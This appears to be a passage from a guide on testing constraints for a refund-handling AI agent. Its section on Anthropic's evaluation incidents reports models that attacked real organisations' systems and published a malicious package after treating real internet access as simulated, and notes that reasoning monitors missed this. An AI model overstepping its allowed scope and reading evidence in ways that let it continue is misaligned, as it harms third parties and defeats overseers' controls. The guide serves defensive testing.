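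The results support the rough conclusion that limiting tools makes an agent only slightly less useful when the job is short and predictable, while strict rules about untrusted data reduce its usefulness much more. Both reduce usefulness more when the agent has to work out its next step from what it reads. A shop with a fixed refund procedure should therefore expect a smaller loss of usefulness than a company with a general office assistant.

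### Which of the four changes does the work

None of the teams in the table tested removal, replacement, data limits and approval separately on the same agent. Iyer and Babu did test removing tools by itself, and Shi and colleagues tested Progent with and without a person reviewing its policies. These results don't show which of the four changes an organisation should adopt first.

The shop could test which constraints work for its own agent, but switching them off one at a time can be misleading. Suppose the harness no longer offers the SQL tool and the database login is read-only. Either constraint alone stops the agent from deleting orders, so switching off just one makes no difference, and both look useless.

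The shop therefore needs to test combinations. Each of the four changes can be on or off, which makes 16 versions of the agent. Approval requires real people, so it is easier to measure separately, and the other three changes make eight versions. Running each version on the same 50 test claims takes 400 runs, which is manageable for software working on invented data.

### When the stated limit is not the real one

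In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first report on the incidents, describes the cause as a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment. Neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

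In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. The first incidents that Anthropic found affected three organisations. By late July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

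The false statement about internet access also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

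Reviewing the records afterwards could not reliably replace checking the connection. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. One type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth.

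These tests were unusual because the models ran without their normal safeguards and their task was to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But an ordinary company can easily make the same configuration mistake, for instance by writing "the agent cannot delete email" in its plan while the agent's login still allows it.

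Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) introduces rules that require the company and its testing partners to confirm that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They must also make sure that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way around the limits. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong.

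### A test procedure for the refund agent

The shop should run its tests on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment account that can't move real money. Before each session, someone should confirm from inside the copy that it can't reach the live systems.

A tester should attempt every removed action directly instead of asking the agent to do it, because a cautious model might refuse and hide a permission that is still there. The tester should try each call through the harness and then with the agent's login alone, since one limit can hide a gap in the other.

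| Forbidden action | Where to check that it failed |
|---|---|
| Delete an email | The test mailbox |
| Create a rule that redirects incoming mail | The mailbox settings |
| Change an order with an SQL command | The test database |
| Pay a new recipient | The test payment account |
| Refund $200 without approval | The test payment account |
| Refund the same item twice | The test payment account |

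The last two limits may exist only in the harness, because the payment company might accept both refunds. If the refunds succeed with the login alone, the shop needs to make sure the agent can never use that login outside the harness.

A call can also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a misspelt tool name, so the tester should repeat it with an account that has the necessary permission and check that it works. The tester should also test the permitted actions by running invented claims modelled on real ones, including some awkward ones, and counting how often the new limits block a refund that a customer is owed.

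**A test can send marked data towards forbidden destinations.** The shop can create a customer with a unique name and bank account number, then try to get those details into the shared channel, another customer's email and a web address. The tester should look for them at each destination, because the agent's report of what it did may be wrong. The tester should also check the requests sent to the AI provider. A search for the exact account number will miss a version with added spaces or only the last few digits, so the tester should search for those too.

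The shop can test how well the finance manager catches bad requests by occasionally adding a false claim to the approval queue, such as a refund for an item that isn't in the order. The manager should know that this happens but not when, and the harness must ensure that no money is paid if the manager approves a test claim. The results give a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the manager catches 12 of 20 test claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. One test claim a week is probably enough, since each one adds to the manager's work.

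**The tests need repeating after every change of model or tool.** A limit that works with one model can fail with another. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), an enforcement system reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo tasks from 47.3% to 2.5% with GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. With Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because Grok-4 rarely produced a safety flag in a form that the software could read. A new login, an updated harness or a changed setting at the payment company can also stop a limit from working.

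If 60 independent test attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 4.9%, using the same 95% calculation as for the refund errors. An attacker who adapts may also do better than any of the 60. The shop should keep the old tests so that it can compare results over time, and add new ones each round.

### What developers say about the cost

Benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent can no longer complete under its limits, but not the work of building those limits or the features a team drops because of them. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users (*The Perils of Agency*, June 2026). Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

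Fifteen had made their agents more predictable by fixing some of the actions, answers or output formats in advance. One had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. This may be an improvement for a job like the shop's refunds, because customers want the same rules to apply every time. Losing flexibility matters more for a product that people buy because it can handle unexpected requests.

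More developers mentioned the engineering work (22) than lost performance. They had to write rules for tools, prompts and stored data, then maintain them as new attacks appeared. Seventeen worried that the controls themselves were inconsistent, often because another model did the checking. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, for example because they had too few realistic cases to test.

The interviews recorded what these developers noticed and didn't measure how much performance their agents lost. The developers all worked for one company and had experience dealing with agents' risks, so they may have been more aware of the problems than most developers.

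The shop can estimate part of the cost of its lost flexibility in dollars. If the new limits leave 30 of the 200 weekly claims for staff, and each takes six minutes, that is three hours of work a week, or $90 at $30 an hour. The shop can then find which limit leaves the most claims for staff and try to improve that one first.
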